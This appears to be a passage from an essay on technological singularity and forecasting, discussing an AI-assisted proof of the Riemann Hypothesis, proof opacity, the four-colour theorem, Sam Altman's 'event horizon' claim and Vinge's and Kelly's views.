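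A person can know that a theorem is true without knowing why. Someone who understands the proof can say which ideas it depends on and whether they would work on a related problem. Alpöge guided the approach until, as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". For a few days nobody, including Alpöge, understood the proof in this way.

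The shorter version suggests that such a gap can close. It is less than a two-hundredth of the original's length, and a small group of specialists could work through its 76,000 lines, many of which will be routine, in a few months. Shortening a proof does not explain it, but if the specialists eventually teach the argument to students, the first version will have been opaque only in the weaker of Humphreys's two senses, in which people can overcome the opacity by learning more.

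In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map by having a computer check nearly two thousand cases. Twenty years later other mathematicians had reduced the number to 633, but there is still no proof that a person can comfortably check by hand. People understand the strategy well and take the cases on trust. Mathematicians have gone on predicting and discovering things, much as meteorologists do with simulations they can't follow. Even if people never understood the Riemann proof, that would limit what they could explain, and it would affect forecasting only where a forecast needed the missing explanation.

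### Whether the event horizon is behind us

In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, began his essay *The Gentle Singularity* by announcing that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". In Vinge's sense, this would mean that nobody could see what was coming next, but Altman went on to make forecasts. He expected systems that could work out new insights in 2026 and robots that could do real-world tasks in 2027. He also thought that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes.

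Altman's forecast for 2026 was right, as the year's mathematics shows, and his forecast about robots has another year to come true. He placed us already past the event horizon, so his success is a problem for anyone who thinks that foresight ends there. But he probably meant that the horizon is a point of no return. A traveller who crosses the event horizon of a large black hole notices nothing special at that moment but can't turn back. Altman seems to have meant that the process is under way and will not stop, which is a confident prediction and the opposite of Vinge's claim that we can't see past the horizon.

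He even denied that there is any break to notice, writing that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards" but is one smooth curve. Kelly, who called the Singularity an ongoing illusion when he reposted his essay in 2026, relies on nearly the same observation. The two men could agree on all the data and still disagree about whether the Singularity has begun, as Kelly would say it never will.

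Fisher and Severini argued in 2025 that disputes of this kind rest more on people's views of history than on facts about the technology. This fits Altman and Kelly well, because whether a smooth curve contains a turning point depends on what one thinks separates one age from another, and better measurements of AI won't resolve that. The argument fits less well when people forecast specific dates and numbers. Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast within days of METR's estimate, though their views of history had presumably stayed the same.

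Even a forecast with a date may need someone to judge whether the event has happened. One question from the 2022 tournament asks whether AGI will exist by 2030, the last year of Vinge's window. The organizers chose to settle it by whether Nick Bostrom says AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.
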